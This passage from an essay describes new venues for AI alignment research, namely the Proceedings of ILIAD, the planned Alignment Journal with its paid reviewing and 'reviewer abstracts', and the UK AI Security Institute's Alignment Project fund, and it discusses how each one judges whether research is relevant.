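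The first proceedings contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organizers randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so they often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next round, the organizers planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and double that for an excellent one, whether the review was positive or negative.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* also has an unusual standard for accepting papers. The organizers ask whether a paper was worth writing and whether at least a few researchers will find it much more useful than what already exists, rather than whether it is novel enough to publish. They would rather send a paper elsewhere if another venue can review it substantially better. Authors don't need to manufacture novelty under this standard, so a paper that compares existing definitions of "agent" could qualify. But the standard won't exclude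 a topic just because it has little to do with AI risk, since a few enthusiasts can find almost anything useful.

The new Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment. In *An alignment journal*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (2026) wrote that it would begin with foundational research, especially work that needs closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. The advisory board includes Aaronson, who signed the 2008 statement. Reviewers will judge mainly whether a paper is theoretically sound and deepens understanding of alignment. They won't try to predict its long-term effect on the world, because the organizers don't think a journal can do that reliably. By this standard, a paper is relevant if it helps other theorists understand alignment, and someone else has to decide whether that understanding makes AI safer.

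When a reader asked about publishing speculative philosophy, one of the organizers replied that a new journal in a technical field takes a risk by including subjects with less objective standards, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." The organizer knew that importance is subjective in pure mathematics too, but thought outsiders might not see it that way. This is Akerlof's hardness bias, and the organizer explained why someone who doesn't share it might still act on it. They added that a journal that excluded the work that really matters would be pointless, and asked for examples of philosophy papers it ought to publish.

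The organizers' second post, also titled *An alignment journal* (2026), criticizes the forums because they rarely provide deep expert review of any but the most popular work. The organizers propose paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible scheme pays $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and doubles this for an excellent review. At the basic rate, a ten-page paper would cost $300 per reviewer and a forty-page paper $900. The organizers recognize that this could make editors prefer short papers, and think that may be appropriate. It would also counteract the drift towards longer papers that Ellison described in economics, because an editor who asks for another ten pages would have to pay reviewers to read them.

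The scheme pays reviewers nothing extra for pages in appendices, so it doesn't reward them for checking proofs placed there. The organizers suggest adjusting the page count in such cases.

Each accepted paper will also come with a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer explains who should read it and what its strengths, weaknesses and caveats are. A reviewer of the original Adam paper could have written that its theorem didn't cover neural networks. This would have warned readers without anyone having to reject a useful paper. Authors can ask for changes to the abstract and withdraw the paper if they don't get them, which might tempt reviewers to soften their criticism. The organizers had worried about disputes between authors and reviewers when they tried the idea at ILIAD's 2025 conference, but found very little conflict.

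Funders can ask for relevance before the research starts. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million whose research areas include computational complexity and game theory. Its staff published an agenda explaining which problems they want theorists to work on and why. Applicants can therefore start from an existing argument for relevance instead of inventing one after proving a theorem. But many researchers may then depend on the same argument. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, is also on the Alignment Journal's advisory board, so a theorist who thinks the agenda is mistaken may find some of the same people advising the new journal.
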